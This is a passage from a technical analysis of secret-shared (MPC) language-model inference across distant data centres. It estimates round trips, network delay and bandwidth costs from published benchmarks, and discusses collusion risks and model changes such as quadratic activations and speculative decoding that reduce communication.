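| Lu and colleagues, BumbleBee | 2 | LLaMA-7B | one token after a prompt of 8 | 8.0 min | the owner |
| *FuseFSS* | 2 and a dealer | LLaMA-7B | one pass over 64 tokens | 8.9 s | everyone, by default |
| *FuseFSS* | 2 and a dealer | Llama 3.1 8B | one pass over 64 tokens | 10.6 s | everyone, by default |

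Only PUMA's time is for weights that none of the computing parties could read, and it is one of the slowest in the table.

### One pass and one generated token

The 27 seconds for Llama 2 7B cover a single pass over the 128-token prompt, which gives the first token of an answer. This works out to about 0.2 seconds per token for processing the prompt, but it doesn't measure how fast the system generates an answer. If the parties repeated the whole pass for every new token, a 500-token answer would take nearly four hours.

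Ordinary systems avoid this by storing the attention results for earlier tokens, so that each decoding step processes only the newest one. Parties under MPC could store shares of the same results. The time for such a step can be estimated from the short-prompt runs in *FuseFSS*, where LLaMA-7B took 5.6 seconds for 16 tokens, 6.5 for 32 and 8.9 for 64. Extending the trend down to one token gives about 4.6 seconds. The time stays this high because the parties still have to use every weight and go through every round. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 40 minutes, even with hardly any network delay.

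Generating text is much slower than the headline times for a single pass suggest, because each new token needs its own pass. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) count token-by-token decoding and the nonlinear layers among the main bottlenecks. They regard trusted hardware as the approach that works at large scale today.

### What different papers call a WAN

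*PermLLM* claims results "within 3 Seconds under WAN" in its full title. Its test used a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds, about the same as between London and Paris. *FuseFSS* uses a latency of 4 milliseconds. According to its formula, this is a full round trip, less than half the time Microsoft measured between Frankfurt and Zurich.

The same formula, a version of the sum given earlier that counts the data in both directions, makes it possible to see how much the label matters. A BERT-base pass takes 1.02 seconds of computing and 0.891 GB of messages per party, and the projected total on the 4-millisecond network is 9.94 seconds. This implies 1,116 rounds. With a delay of 250 milliseconds, roughly that between London and Sydney, the total becomes:

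**1.02 s + 2 × 0.891 GB ÷ 0.4 GB per second + 1,116 × 0.25 s ≈ 284 s**

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the delays that other papers use, with the bandwidth fixed at 400 MB per second. The maximum distance is how far apart the sites could be if light took the shortest path through ordinary fibre. BOLT is an earlier two-party system, and its network settings come from Kei and Chow.

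| Source of the WAN setting | RTT | Bandwidth | Maximum distance | BERT-base pass at this RTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 ms | 50 MB/s | 410 km | 10 s |
| Kei and Chow | 4 ms | 400 MB/s | 410 km | 10 s |
| *FuseFSS* | 4 ms | 400 MB/s | 410 km | 10 s |
| *PermLLM* | 10 ms | 125 MB/s | 1,020 km | 17 s |
| BOLT | 40 ms | 25 MB/s | 4,090 km | 50 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 ms | 12.5 MB/s | 4,090 km | 50 s |
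| Gupta and colleagues | 60 ms | 37 MB/s | 6,130 km | 72 s |
| Huang and colleagues | 70 ms | 70 MB/s to 50 GB/s | 7,150 km | 84 s |
| Distant continents, for comparison | 250 ms | – | – | 284 s |

The choice of network also affects how much faster one system looks than another. Without a projected delay, *FuseFSS* needs 29% less time than *Sigma* for BERT-base. This advantage falls to 11% with a delay of 4 milliseconds and to about 1% with 250 milliseconds. *FuseFSS* saves computing and data but, judging from its numbers, needs nearly as many rounds as *Sigma* (1,116 compared with 1,128).

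### A factor of eight between bits and bytes

Three of the papers in the table use a 4-millisecond WAN, but one has an eighth of the bandwidth of the other two. Lu and colleagues limited their link to 400 megabits per second. Kei and Chow say they use the same settings, but their text gives 400 megabytes per second. Although one of their tables gives the figure in megabits, the times in it fit only the larger bandwidth. *FuseFSS* also uses 400 megabytes per second.

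Kei and Chow ran both parties on one server, with an Nvidia A40 GPU for each, and calculated the network time instead of sending messages over a network. Their largest model, BERT-large, has 340 million weights and took 176 seconds on this WAN, with 28 GB of communication. They report 66 seconds for BERT-base, over four times as fast as BumbleBee's 292 seconds.

At 400 megabits per second, the formula would give about 430 seconds for BERT-base, which is slower than BumbleBee. The formula adds the times for sending data in each direction. If the link can carry both directions at full speed at once, the time falls to about 220 seconds, which is a modest lead over BumbleBee instead of a fourfold one. BumbleBee's encrypted matrix products need more computing but less communication, so a slow link favors it in this comparison.

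### Checking the cost of a round

Gupta and colleagues also tested a wide-area network with a 60-millisecond round-trip time and a bandwidth of 293 megabits per second. A pass over 128 tokens took 6.06 minutes with Llama 2 7B and 8.78 minutes with Llama 2 13B. Both times were 12 to 13 times as long as on their local network.

Sending 12.35 GB over this link takes 5.6 minutes, or 2.8 if each direction carries half of the data at the same time. Data transfer therefore accounts for about half or more of the smaller model's running time, so delay was probably not the main reason it was slow. More bandwidth would have helped at least as much as a shorter link.

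BERT-base is better for estimating the delay per round because it sends less data. It took 58 seconds on this WAN. Subtracting the 2 seconds it took on the local network and the time needed to send 0.99 GB of data leaves 29 to 43 seconds of network delay. Dividing by the 1,128 rounds implied by *FuseFSS* gives 26 to 38 milliseconds per round, which is much closer to the one-way trip of 30 milliseconds than to the RTT of 60. This estimate assumes that both papers ran *Sigma* with about the same number of rounds.

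This supports the earlier guess that FSS parties wait only for a one-way trip because they can send at the same moment. It also explains most of the gap between the roughly 100 exchanges per layer in the protocol descriptions and the 38 round trips implied by the timings from Huang and colleagues. The *FuseFSS* count works out to 94 exchanges per layer, and 94 one-way trips take as long as 47 round trips.

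The figure of 284 seconds at 250 milliseconds of latency is therefore probably too high, and two to three minutes is more likely. For a 32-layer model split between Virginia and London, 94 one-way trips per layer add up to about two minutes of delay per token.

### Computing on shuffled values

*PermLLM* reports 3 seconds per token at an RTT of 10 milliseconds, so each token can take at most 300 full round trips, compared with about 3,000 exchanges for FSS in a 32-layer model. At an RTT of 250 milliseconds with the same bandwidth, a token in *PermLLM* would take at most about 75 seconds.

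The saving comes from the nonlinear functions. The parties first randomly shuffle the numbers, and then one party, which doesn't know the order, applies the function to the readable numbers. This works for GELU because it is applied to each number separately, and for softmax because neither the maximum nor the sum depends on the order of the scores.

The shuffling in *PermLLM* gives weaker protection than ordinary MPC. The party that applies the function sees the real intermediate values, and a few unusually large ones might be recognisable in any order. In a model split between countries, the government with access to that party's server could collect such values from every query. Kei and Chow object that STIP, a related system that runs the model on shuffled data, violates the standard security guarantees of MPC. *PermLLM* uses shuffling for less of the calculation, but the objection seems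 to apply to the steps where one party sees the values.

Nillion's *Fission* makes a similar trade-off. It runs the linear layers under MPC, while a separate group of machines evaluates the nonlinear layers in the clear. A developer would therefore need another set of hosts that will not collude with the share holders. In Nillion's tests on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, *Fission* was three to eight times faster than CrypTen.

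Another approach speeds up the nonlinear functions without revealing their inputs. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called outliers, which force a protocol to allow for a wide range of numbers. *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) handles the outliers so that the range is narrower, which makes softmax more than five times as fast. Holders on different continents would probably gain less, because halving the number of bits saves only one of the eight rounds in the comparison circuit described earlier.

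### What public weights save

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol 11 to 14 times faster than *Sigma*, whose first author is also Gupta. For Llama 2 7B, that speedup would cut *Sigma*'s 27 seconds to about 2. Two servers run a model whose weights anyone can download, and neither learns the user's prompt. The user's device can check the result, so the protocol doesn't rely on the servers to follow the rules, but they must not collude.

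The protocol also works with the much larger Llama 2 70B, which a device can use while storing only 179 MB, instead of the 140 GB it would need to run the model locally. Each server does no more work than it would for unprotected use of the model.

When the weights are public, the servers can compute the matrix products without a Beaver triple, a mask for the weights or any messages. In the earlier example, the weight was 7 and the value was 2, split into shares of 5 and 7. If both servers know the weight, one multiplies 7 × 5 = 35 and keeps the last digit, 5, while the other multiplies 7 × 7 = 49 and keeps 9. The new shares add up to 14, which has the same last digit as 7 × 2.

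This can't be the whole explanation. *FuseFSS* measured *Sigma* on BERT-base and found that nonlinear functions and related steps took 56% of the running time. Even if everything else took no time, the system would be only 1.8 times faster. A gain of 11 to 14 times also requires much faster nonlinear steps.

Since the servers do no extra work, the user's device probably calculates those steps itself, on readable numbers. It would then send fresh shares to both servers for each group of matrix products and add up the replies. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so with four exchanges per layer, each token would take 320 round trips between the device and the servers. A user in London with one server in Virginia would wait about 25 seconds per token for the messages, not counting computation.

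If the protocol does work this way, a developer couldn't use it to keep weights secret, even if the servers held them only as shares, because the device would have access to the inputs and outputs of each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, about 4,096 different inputs and their outputs are enough to calculate every weight, and each token the model processes supplies one such pair.

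## Measurements between real sites and services in operation

Most of the delays in the last two sections were calculated, or measured with software that holds messages back on purpose. Tests with machines on different continents are rarer, but they confirm how much delay a chain of round trips adds. A small image classifier took 0.3 seconds when the machines holding the shares were all in Stockholm, and 73 seconds when they were split between Stockholm and Seoul. World, an identity project that checks iris scans for millions of people, already uses MPC in daily operation. Its protocol needs far fewer rounds than a language model, but its designers still expected all the machines to be in one datacenter.

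### Five placements of the same software

Around 2020, research groups ran small neural networks over intercontinental cloud links with the three- and four-party systems BLAZE, Trident and SWIFT. Seo and colleagues have since tested five placements, from a single site in Stockholm to sites on three continents, using the same software and type of machine in each.

Three parties each ran CrypTen on a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), with two virtual processors and 1 GB of memory. Each party held an additive share of the weights and of the input, so all three would have had to collude to read either. Each run processed one input, and each time below is the average of three runs. LeNet is a five-layer image classifier, and ResNet-18 is a larger one with 18 layers. A zone is one or more datacenters that AWS treats as a single site.

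| Placement | RTT | Bandwidth | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One zone in Stockholm | 0.20 ms | 610 MB/s | 0.31 s | 6.16 s |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.16 ms | 610 MB/s | 0.59 s | 7.11 s |
| London–Paris–Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 110–340 MB/s | 9.13 s | 43.88 s |
| Seoul–Stockholm | 250 ms | 15 MB/s | 72.67 s | 309.91 s |
| South Africa–Sweden–South Korea | 170–295 ms | 12–23 MB/s | 83.62 s | 365.97 s |

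LeNet ran about 234 times slower between Seoul and Stockholm than within one Stockholm zone, and ResNet-18 ran about 50 times slower. As in the simulations, the smaller model slowed by a larger factor because it does so little computation. Within Stockholm, LeNet ran 20 times as fast as ResNet-18, but judging from the timings it still needs about a third as many round trips. The distance added more time to ResNet-18, 304 seconds compared with 72 for LeNet.

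### Separating delay from bandwidth

In these tests, the round-trip time between Seoul and Stockholm was over a thousand times the one inside a zone, and the bandwidth was about 40 times lower. Seo and colleagues wanted a practical benchmark and did not try to separate the effects of latency and bandwidth, but their measurements make it possible to do so.

The two Stockholm placements have the same bandwidth, so the difference between them comes from delay alone. The RTT is 0.96 milliseconds longer in the second one, and LeNet takes 0.28 seconds longer:

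**0.28 s ÷ 0.00096 s ≈ 292 round trips**

The same calculation for ResNet-18 gives 0.95 ÷ 0.00096, or about 990 round trips. If delay were the only factor, these two numbers would also predict the times for the distant placements. The table uses the longest RTT in each placement.

| Placement | LeNet, predicted | LeNet, measured | ResNet-18, predicted | ResNet-18, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
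| London–Paris–Stockholm | 9.6 s | 9.1 s | 38 s | 44 s |
| Seoul–Stockholm | 73 s | 73 s | 253 s | 310 s |
| South Africa–Sweden–South Korea | 86 s | 84 s | 298 s | 366 s |

Delay explains essentially all of LeNet's running time. ResNet-18 takes 6, 56 and 68 seconds longer than predicted, probably because of the time needed to send its data. Multiplying each gap by the bandwidth of the slowest link gives between 0.7 and 0.85 GB in all three cases, as expected if the same messages were sent over links of different bandwidths. So about 80% of ResNet-18's time between Seoul and Stockholm was delay and 18% was data transfer.

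The calculation depends on a difference of less than a millisecond between two rounded round-trip times, so the counts could easily be off by 10%. It still fits the measurements better than I would expect by chance.

The low bandwidth may also have been avoidable. In each distant placement, multiplying the longest RTT by the lowest bandwidth gives 3.5 to 3.8 MB, which is the pattern a fixed TCP window produces. With the larger window and parallel connections that Kumar and colleagues used, ResNet-18 might have taken a little over 250 seconds between Seoul and Stockholm instead of 310.

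Faster processors would have helped much less. ResNet-18 took 6 seconds in a single zone, so even an infinitely fast computer would have cut the running time between Seoul and Stockholm by only about 2%. The slowdown relative to a single zone would also have risen far above 50-fold, because the local time would have shrunk while the network delay stayed the same.

### What the tests suggest about real software

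The timings imply 58 round trips per layer for LeNet and 55 for ResNet-18, while the simulations by Huang and colleagues imply only about 10 for similar networks. Part of the gap comes from the extra rounds that a third party requires. The rest may come from Gloo, the library that carries CrypTen's messages. If Gloo adds up three machines' values by passing them around in a ring, each round of the protocol takes several trips.

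None of these tests used a language model, so the factor of five or six may not carry over exactly. But a developer who simply installed CrypTen in three countries would probably see delays several times as long as the two-holder estimates suggest.

The software could also easily save time when it runs several models. Seo and colleagues built their system to combine the predictions of several organisations' models, so they repeated the tests with three. Between Seoul and Stockholm, three LeNets took 218 seconds, almost exactly three times the 73 seconds for one. The models don't depend on each other, so their messages could travel together. For models as small as LeNet, the total should then have stayed close to the time for one.

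Adding parties slows inference even when there is no distance between them. With all the parties on one laptop, a small image classifier took 0.47 seconds with two parties, 1.2 seconds with three and 3.3 seconds with five, compared with half a millisecond without MPC. Splitting a model between five countries instead of two would therefore require considerably more computing, although the longest link would still affect the latency of a single query more.

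AWS's own network carried the traffic between regions, over private connections that Seo and colleagues had to set up. Independent organisations with their own datacenters would have to arrange similar connections or use the public internet, where delays vary more.

### Statistics are easier to compute at a distance

Simple statistics need far fewer rounds than neural networks, and several groups have computed them between continents in seconds or minutes.

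In *Selective MPC*, Humphries, Veitch and colleagues (2021) calculated totals and averages that a browser company might want, such as how many users block a particular tracker. The servers add random noise under MPC, so the published figure reveals little about any one user. In the long-distance tests, half the servers were in Ohio and the rest were in either Northern California or Frankfurt. The times below are for semi-honest servers.

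| Task | Ohio only | Ohio–Northern California | Ohio–Frankfurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 statistic, 3 servers | 0.04 s | 2.3 s | 4.5 s |
| 1 statistic, 20 servers | 0.57 s | 3.2 s | 5.7 s |
| 1,000 statistics, 5 servers | 2.4 s | 33 s | 64 s |
| 10,000 statistics, 5 servers | 20 s | 308 s | 602 s |

Light in fibre takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel from Ohio to Frankfurt and back, so computing a single statistic can involve at most about 67 full round trips. LeNet requires more than four times as many.

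Going from 3 servers to 20 made the calculation 15 times slower inside Ohio but only 27% slower between Ohio and Frankfurt. With three servers, protection against servers that actively cheat made the calculation take five times as long inside Ohio but only 26% longer between Ohio and Frankfurt. These results are encouraging for a developer who wants many share holders and doesn't trust them all to follow the protocol. However, the protection assumes that most of the servers are honest, and a protocol that adds more rounds of communication would add more delay.

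The last two rows show the same inefficiency as the three LeNets. The software spread the statistics over each server's 64 processor cores, so with 10,000 statistics, each core handled about 156. The run took 602 seconds, or about 3.9 seconds per statistic on each core, which is close to the time for one statistic on its own. The cores apparently waited for a full set of round trips for every statistic, although they could have sent the messages for many statistics together.

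Another way to cope with distance is to do as little as possible under MPC. *STAR* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to stop scientists from running many statistical tests and reporting only the favourable ones. The scientist calculates most of each test alone, on homomorphically encrypted data. Servers that each hold a share of the decryption key then do a single division under MPC, reveal the result and record it publicly.

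Servan-Schreiber and colleagues tried five arrangements of three to five servers, drawn from sites in the US, Germany, Brazil and Japan. A test took between a few seconds and about nine minutes, depending on the arrangement and the size of the dataset. They simulated the step that turns encrypted values into shares, so a complete system might take longer. Even one division accounted for a significant part of the total time, and a transformer needs at least one division per layer for every token.

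Aslett (2016), in *Cryptographically secure multiparty evaluation of system reliability*, used no back-and-forth communication. In the example, the designer of a car's braking system wanted to hide the design, and the four component makers wanted to hide their test data. The designer, on a server in Dublin, encrypted a table and sent it to California, São Paulo, Sydney and Tokyo in turn. Each manufacturer multiplied its own encrypted data into the table before passing it on, and the last one sent the encrypted result back to Dublin.

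The whole trip took 2 hours and 18 minutes, of which 51 minutes were spent sending files. Signal travel time over the five crossings accounted for at most a second or two of this. The transfers were slow because the table was large, at 5.5 GB even after compression when it left Dublin. More bandwidth would have helped a great deal, though it would have done almost nothing for LeNet.

### World's iris-matching service

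World gives people a digital proof that they are human and have signed up only once. A device called an orb photographs a person's irises and turns each image into a code of 12,800 bits. The service then compares the new codes with everyone else's. A single database of iris codes would attract attackers, so World splits the codes into shares.

*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with three parties, any two of which could together reconstruct the codes. An earlier version had only two parties, according to *World*, Least Authority's notice about a security audit completed in November 2024. By March 2026, the service was handling proofs for nearly 18 million users, according to The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* (2026).

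Two codes match if few enough of their bits differ. The parties find this out in two steps:

1. They multiply the codes bit by bit and add up the results. Each party can do this on its own shares, and needs to send only one small number per pair of codes, however long the codes are.
2. They compare the total with a threshold, using shares of individual bits. This takes many rounds.

The first step cuts the messages for a database of a million codes from about 3 GB to 2 MB. It relies on no two parties colluding. Three holders of a language model could use the same method for their weight matrices.

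Each party in the test had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and a network connection of up to 400 GB per second. The GPUs sent messages straight to the network hardware, without using the main processor. Checking 32 people against 4.2 million stored codes took 1.94 seconds. The threshold comparisons took 81% of that time, and the multiplications took much less, as they do in a secret-shared transformer.

The system compared 4.29 billion pairs of codes per second. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports a company figure of only 50 million comparisons per second for a later version. The two figures probably count different things. Each person has two irises, and the system tries each code in 31 slightly rotated positions, so checking one person takes 62 comparisons. At that rate, the 2024 speed is about 69 million people per second.

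### Where the machines are

World's own organisations run none of the machines. Biometric Update names four operators: the engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, the research university KAIST in South Korea, and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The article does not give the servers' locations, and an operator can control a server in another country, so the computation may not span three continents as the list of operators suggests.

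Before World announced these operators, Bloemen and colleagues predicted that the machines would share a datacenter because the service needs so much speed. No public source cited here gives the machines' actual locations.

Their design would be a poor choice for distant machines because it sends less data even when this requires more rounds. It adds shared bits one after another, which takes 31 rounds for a 32-bit comparison, while the parallel circuit described earlier would need fewer than ten with two holders. The steps they describe take roughly 70 rounds in total, including 22 to combine 4.2 million yes-or-no answers into one.

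At the delay Microsoft measured between Sweden and South Korea, 70 rounds would take 9 seconds if each needs only a one-way trip, or 18 seconds if each needs a round trip. A batch of 32 people would then take 11 to 20 seconds instead of 2, a wait that a person standing in front of an orb could tolerate.

The volume of data is a bigger obstacle. Each party sends about 21 bytes per comparison, or 175 GB for the batch. Sending this would take three and a half seconds at 50 GB per second, the fastest link Huang and colleagues modelled, but more than three hours on the 15 MB per second connection between Seoul and Stockholm. Larger batches would spread the delay over more people but would not reduce the data per person.

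World's service shows that MPC on GPUs can serve millions of people when its operators come from several countries. It provides little evidence that a language model could run across continents, because a model with 32 layers needs thousands of rounds of communication for each token.

### Do share holders in one building count as separate?

Putting all the machines in one datacenter removes nearly all of the delay, but Huang and colleagues object that collusion is hard to prevent there. Whoever controls the building can reach every machine in it, and so can the local police.

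Collusion is mostly done by people and organisations, so separate operators make it harder wherever the machines are. If a German university and a Korean one each control their own server, a dishonest employee at one of them, or a hacker who steals one operator's passwords, gets only one share.

Putting machines in distant countries doesn't guarantee that they are independently controlled. Seo and colleagues rented all their machines, in South Africa, Sweden and South Korea, from Amazon. That was fine for measuring speed, but in a real service it would have given one American company physical control of every share.

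The table shows how many shares each kind of attacker could reach under three arrangements. It assumes that a different organisation is responsible for each share.

| Attacker | One building, separate operators | Several countries, one cloud company | Several countries, separate datacenter owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee of one share holder | one | one | one |
| Company that runs the building or cloud | possibly all | possibly all | one |
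| Government of a host country | possibly all | one, or all if it can command the cloud company | one |

Separate encryption keys improve the first two arrangements somewhat. If each operator encrypts its own disks and keeps the key elsewhere, someone who takes the machines while they are switched off gets nothing useful. But a running server has its share in memory. Trusted hardware can encrypt the memory too, but Bloemen and colleagues point out that researchers regularly find ways to break such protections, and a government that has seized the machines would have plenty of time to try to break them.

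Operators abroad could stop the service after a raid by refusing to take part in further computation, but this would not protect shares that the government had already copied. In World's three-party design, copies of two shares would be enough to reconstruct the data.

Co-location is therefore a reasonable defence against dishonest staff, hackers and rival companies, as long as the operators really are separate, but a weak one against the government of the country where the building is.

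Using neighbouring countries is a compromise that suits iris matching much better than language models. Between Frankfurt and Zurich, World's 70 rounds would add about 0.6 seconds to a batch if the link could carry the data. The earlier estimate for a 32-layer language model was 52 seconds per token.

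## Changing the model or the decoding to cross the network less often

A developer can also shorten the wait by using a simpler model, which takes fewer rounds of communication per pass, and speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass. Neither requires moving the share holders or changing the cryptography. Together, they could plausibly cut a single user's wait by a factor of about 2.3 to 8 while keeping every weight secret. Larger gains require publishing some of the weights or accepting a noticeably worse model.

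### Simpler functions

Softmax and GELU account for 135 of the 181 rounds in a layer. Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *MPCFormer*, replaced both with quadratic functions. GELU became 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, and softmax became:

**softmax(xᵢ) ≈ (xᵢ + c)² ÷ ((x₁ + c)² + … + (xₙ + c)²)**

Here c is a constant. The holders no longer need to compute a maximum or an exponential. Softmax therefore takes about 29 rounds, nearly all of them for the division, and GELU takes one. Counted as before, this cuts a layer to 76 rounds.

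The new functions change the model's output, so the developer has to retrain it. MPCFormer uses distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the original. It kept 97% of BERT-Base's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and ran 2.2 times as fast. On film reviews, it ran 5.3 times as fast with similar accuracy. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) reports that softmax and GELU take up 86% of BERT-Base's running time for 512 tokens, so even removing both would make it only about seven times as fast.

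These results are for models that classify text. Quadratic functions did much worse in a model with 1.3 billion weights that writes code, which Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*. The ordinary model solved 61% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. The model with a quadratic GELU solved 31.7%. With a quadratic softmax, training failed and the model solved none.

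One reason may be that a square also grows for very negative numbers. With c = 5, a score of −10 gets the same weight as a score of 0, whereas real softmax would give the −10 about 1/22,000 as much.

ReLU avoids this problem because it turns negative scores into zero. Rathee and colleagues divided each score's ReLU by the sum of all the ReLUs, and the model still solved 59.8% of the problems. Replacing GELU with ReLU didn't reduce accuracy. With both changes, a layer would take about 92 rounds, roughly half the original.

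However, a better protocol can provide much of this saving. Kei and Chow's softmax already reduces a layer to 106 rounds without changing the model much, and going from 106 to 92 shortens the wait by only about 13%.

Closer approximations of GELU preserve accuracy but save few rounds. Zhu and colleagues use x above 2.7, zero below −2.7 and a fourth-degree polynomial in between. The holders still need comparisons to determine which piece applies. *CryptoGen* (2026) computes a polynomial of this kind as one quadratic inside another, which saves a single round.

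### Making part of the model public

Rathee and colleagues also reduced the number of layers that need protection. They started from a public model with 26 layers and fine-tuned only the last 13 on private data. The user's device runs the first 13 layers by itself and then starts the MPC.

The public layers have to come first, because once the calculation has used a secret weight, every later nonlinear step has to stay inside MPC, even in a layer whose weights are public.

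Making half of the model's layers public halves the rounds of communication, and on three tasks the model kept 93% to 100% of the performance of a fully fine-tuned one. But the user receives the weights of the public layers. That is fine for a company that adapts an open model, but a developer who trained the whole model privately would be disclosing half of it.

Deleting layers instead of making them public would keep all the model's remaining weights secret, but it lowers performance more. Rathee and colleagues found that deleting half the layers lowered the HumanEval score from 61% to 49.4%, while making half of them public lowered it to 56.7%.

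Combining several techniques made their models 3.6 to 11.3 times faster, on a network with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Most of the gain beyond a factor of two would disappear for a lone user on a long link. One technique merges attention heads, but the heads already run in parallel and share their rounds. Another leaves a large public weight matrix W unchanged and adds two small secret matrices, A and B:

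**output = XW + (XA)B**

The holders can compute XW without sending messages. For a matrix with 3,200 rows and columns, computing XAB then takes 25 times fewer multiplications than multiplying X by a secret matrix of that size. But the holders need XA before they can multiply by B, so this takes two rounds instead of one.

*SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a system for two servers, also makes A public, which brings the count back to one round. Both servers can read about 99% of the parameters. The system also caps the attention scores so that softmax doesn't have to find their maximum. On RoBERTa, a text classifier with 12 layers, it ran up to 1.6 times as fast as Kei and Chow's system, with accuracy within one percentage point of the unprotected model. Every layer still has nonlinear steps under MPC, so the total number of rounds probably changes little.

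*CryptPEFT* (2025) goes further by keeping the secret part outside the public model. The public model sends its results to a small secret neural network and gets nothing back, so only the small network needs MPC. This works only if the valuable part of the model fits in that network.

### Discarding stored context

The holders can also discard some of the attention results they store for earlier tokens. In *MPCACHE*, Zeng, Dong and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B could drop almost 60% of the stored tokens after reading the prompt without losing performance. At each later step, fewer than 20% of the remaining tokens contributed to the result.

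An ordinary system would rank the tokens and look up the best ones. Under MPC, this adds more work than it saves, because the holders can't know which tokens they are choosing. They have to rank the tokens with secure comparisons and then retrieve each one by checking its secret position against every possible position.

Zeng and colleagues group neighbouring tokens into clusters and choose among the clusters. With 1,024 tokens in 64 clusters, retrieving the best quarter took 0.065 seconds instead of 4.8. Each pair of adjacent layers also shares one selection. Overall, decoding ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast and sent 3.4 to 8.4 times less data.

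The saving in rounds is much smaller. Keeping a quarter of the tokens removes two levels from the tournament that finds the maximum, which saves 18 rounds per layer, but choosing the clusters adds comparisons. The method would help a busy service with long prompts more than a single user on a slow link.

### Several tokens per pass

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This works because the large model can process many known tokens at once, as it does with a prompt. It calculates how likely it would have been to choose each drafted token. *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the standard rule:

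**chance of accepting a token = large model's probability ÷ small model's probability, or 1 if that is less**

If the small model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the large one gives it 0.6, the chance of accepting it is 75%. After the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from an adjusted version of the large model's probabilities. If it accepts the whole draft, the same pass of the large model supplies one extra token. A poor draft slows generation, but the text still follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

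Every pass therefore produces at least one token. It produces a second if the first drafted token passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on. If each token has the same independent chance a of passing, and the draft has n tokens, then:

**expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ = (1 − aⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)**

With an acceptance rate of 0.75 and eight drafted tokens, each verification pass produces an average of (1 − 0.75⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.75) ≈ 3.7 tokens. Longer drafts soon stop helping unless the acceptance rate is high.

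| Acceptance rate | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens | 16 drafted tokens | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 84% | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

### Tests without secret sharing

In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) tested a related method over a real internet link with a round-trip time of about 80 milliseconds. A local GPU ran the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, and a cloud GPU ran the 28 in between. Each pass needed only one round trip, which took 64% of the time.

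The system guessed upcoming tokens from short word sequences in its own earlier guesses, instead of using a small model. It produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per pass, and the speed rose from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens per second. Code did best, at 1.43 tokens per pass. Creative writing produced 1.12 and ran slightly slower than without speculation, because checking the extra guesses takes time.

The cloud company can read the weights of the 28 layers it runs, and the prompt isn't well hidden either. A simple attack recovered about 59% of the prompt's tokens from the numbers sent to the cloud, or 35% when the local GPU ran the first eight layers.

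*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 8 billion weights, split into slices across several machines. With a trained draft model, the system produced about four tokens per pass and ran up to 2.6 times as fast. Part of the gain came from checking tokens that seemed unimportant less strictly, which can change the text. The machines were connected by fast datacenter links, so the test provides little evidence about real long-distance networks.

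*WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) puts the draft model and the large model in different cloud regions, where a wrong draft can add a round trip. One more round trip would matter little under MPC, where each pass through the model already takes thousands of rounds.

None of these three systems hides weights by secret sharing. Each machine can read whatever part of the model it runs.

### Speculative decoding inside MPC

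Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, combined speculative decoding with MPC. The user's device drafts tokens with a public model, and then the device and a server check them with the server's private model:

1. They run one secure pass over the draft, which leaves each of them with shares of the private model's probabilities.
2. For each drafted token, the device picks a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the public model's probability.
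3. A secure comparison tells the device whether the result is larger than the private model's probability. If so, the device rejects the token.
4. The device receives the private model's probabilities at the first rejection and draws the next token from them.

Multiplying in step 2 avoids a secure division. The device also retrieves the one probability it needs and then compares only that, instead of comparing all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For eight drafted tokens at an RTT of 80 milliseconds, these changes cut the check from 47 seconds to 4.

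The approach suits slow networks. Processing 16 tokens in a layer took 1.07 to 1.77 times as long as processing one, and the increase was smallest on the network with the longest delay. Fine-tuning the public models to imitate the private ones raised the acceptance rate to between 52% and 84%. The fine-tuning used about a million tokens of the private model's output, which would cost around $10 at commercial prices.

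Li, Guan and colleagues report speedups of 2.1 to 6.0 times. They estimate the saving as 1 ÷ (1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. This formula assumes a draft of unlimited length, so the upper figure looks optimistic. At an acceptance rate of 84%, drafting 16 tokens gives 5.9 tokens per pass, but the pass takes about 1.5 times as long on one of their networks, so the speedup is about 4 times.

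The system is still very slow. With eight drafted tokens, a single layer of Vicuna-7B took 22 seconds at an RTT of 80 milliseconds, so a pass through all 32 layers would take 12 minutes. At the 65% acceptance rate typical for this model, each token would take more than four minutes. The server also holds the private weights in readable form, but the check would work with secret-shared weights, since it needs only shares of the probabilities.

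### Who sees the draft

If the holders also ran the draft model under MPC, they would lose most of the gain, because a four-layer draft model needs as many rounds to generate eight tokens as a 32-layer model needs for one pass. Some machine therefore has to run the draft model in the clear, which exposes the text to that machine.

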